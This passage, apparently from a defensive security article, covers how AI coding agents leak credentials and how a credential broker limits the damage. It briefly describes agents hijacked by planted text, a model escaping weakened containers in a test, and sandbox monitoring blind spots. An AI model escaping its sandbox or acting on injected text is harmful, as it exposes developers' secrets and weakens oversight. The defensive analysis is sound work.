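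GitGuardian also reports that 3.2 percent of commits crediting Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets in 2025, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. Its monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fall to 13 in December, about the same as for human programmers. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a yearly average of 32 per 1,000 can't be higher than the worst month. The monthly trend matters more to someone who uses an agent now.

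In their study of agent skills, Chen and colleagues covered far fewer cases but checked each one more carefully. They searched the skills for signs of credential handling, then ran 3,156 of them in sandboxes with fake credentials, each carrying a unique marker. Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously. They judged 907 harmless because sending the credential was both openly declared and necessary. Without this review, the study would have reported almost three times as many leaky skills as the 520 it published.

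Of the leaky skills, 107 had credentials written into their code. About 72 percent of those showed signs of AI-assisted development, such as a mention of Claude or Copilot in the project's history. Chen and colleagues conclude that coding assistants may be spreading bad coding practices. That may be true, but the figure would be more informative if they had reported how many of the other skills showed the same signs.

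### Finding and replacing the copies

A broker prevents many of these leaks. If the developer's agent has only a placeholder, a saved approval, log or chat transcript can contain only the placeholder. But the broker doesn't protect credentials it doesn't hold, such as a database password that she pastes into a prompt. It may not protect new ones either. If her token can create other tokens, the agent can ask the service for one, and a filter that searches replies for the old token won't recognize the new one.

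She probably also has old copies of the token on her machine. In late 2025, malicious npm packages known as Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from thousands of computers. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 of them and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of the machines were shared servers that build and test software, so the average may be different on a personal laptop. Still, if she moves her token to a broker and deletes only the file she remembers, she may leave several copies for the agent to find. She can cancel the old token and give the broker a new one, so that any remaining copies no longer work and she doesn't have to find them.

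Kenney and colleagues recommend software that detects and removes credentials in chat messages, prompts and logs. For each request, the logs would keep only the name of the connection, the broker's decision and a reference number. Developers can also scan their files before publishing them, but existing scanners often overlook passwords inside saved commands, such as those in the settings files Lakera studied.

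Images are even harder to check, because a tool that searches text won't find a key in a screenshot. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 post by the security software vendor Glow, reports that coding agents had published on GitHub more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations. Developers had asked the agents to attach screenshots of their work for review.

Deleting a published secret isn't enough, since others may have copied it. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed credentials from 107 repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of those projects. Only replacing a credential makes the copied one useless, and many owners don't. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

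### When the boundary fails

All of this assumes that the agent stays in its sandbox and that the broker doesn't leak its secrets. Neither is certain. In a test, a model escaped from deliberately weakened containers.

A flaw in a broker or other service that holds many customers' credentials can expose all of them at once. GitGuardian's researchers found a bug in Smithery.ai, which hosts MCP servers (programs that connect models to outside tools). The bug exposed a token with far more permissions than it needed. An attacker could have used it to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. Those customers could not have prevented this by configuring their own agents correctly.

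Running the broker on a separate machine and using short-lived tokens both limit the damage. But a developer who uses a hosted service controls only the lifetime and permissions of her tokens, and has to trust the provider with the rest.

She may also have trouble finding out that the boundary failed. hi120ki found that Anthropic's service recorded every tool call with its inputs and results, but didn't monitor what programs did inside the sandbox. Customers couldn't install their own monitoring either. If the agent installed a malicious package by mistake, the record would show the installation, but not which files the package then read or what other programs it started. Network limits might stop the package from sending anything out, but an investigator still wouldn't know what it had tried to do.

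### Theft compared with misuse

If the boundary holds, someone who hijacks the agent can misuse the token but can't steal it. Whether the token can be stolen affects how far the harm can spread and how easily the developer can stop it.

| | A copied token | Misuse through a broker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it works | On any machine | Only through the broker |
| What it allows | Everything the token permits | Only what the token and the broker both permit |
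| When it ends | When the token expires or someone cancels it | When someone stops the agent or disconnects the broker |
| What the developer can examine | Whatever the service records | The broker's log of requests, if it keeps one |

Suppose planted text hijacks a user's agent at two in the morning and she notices at nine. If the broker allows 60 requests an hour, the agent has made at most 420. She can disconnect the broker, read the log and undo what she finds. If the agent had held the token and sent it to an outsider, stopping the agent wouldn't help, because the outsider could keep using the token from his own computer. She would have to realize that the token was gone and cancel it. The service might have a record of the outsider's requests, but she would have to separate them from her own.

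Misuse can still be as harmful as theft while it lasts. One permitted request can delete a repository, and a few hundred may be enough to copy a small one. She can restore a deleted repository from a backup, but she can't make private code secret again once the agent has posted it publicly. For actions she can't reverse, she needs the broker to refuse the request or wait for her approval, because she would read the log only after the damage was done.
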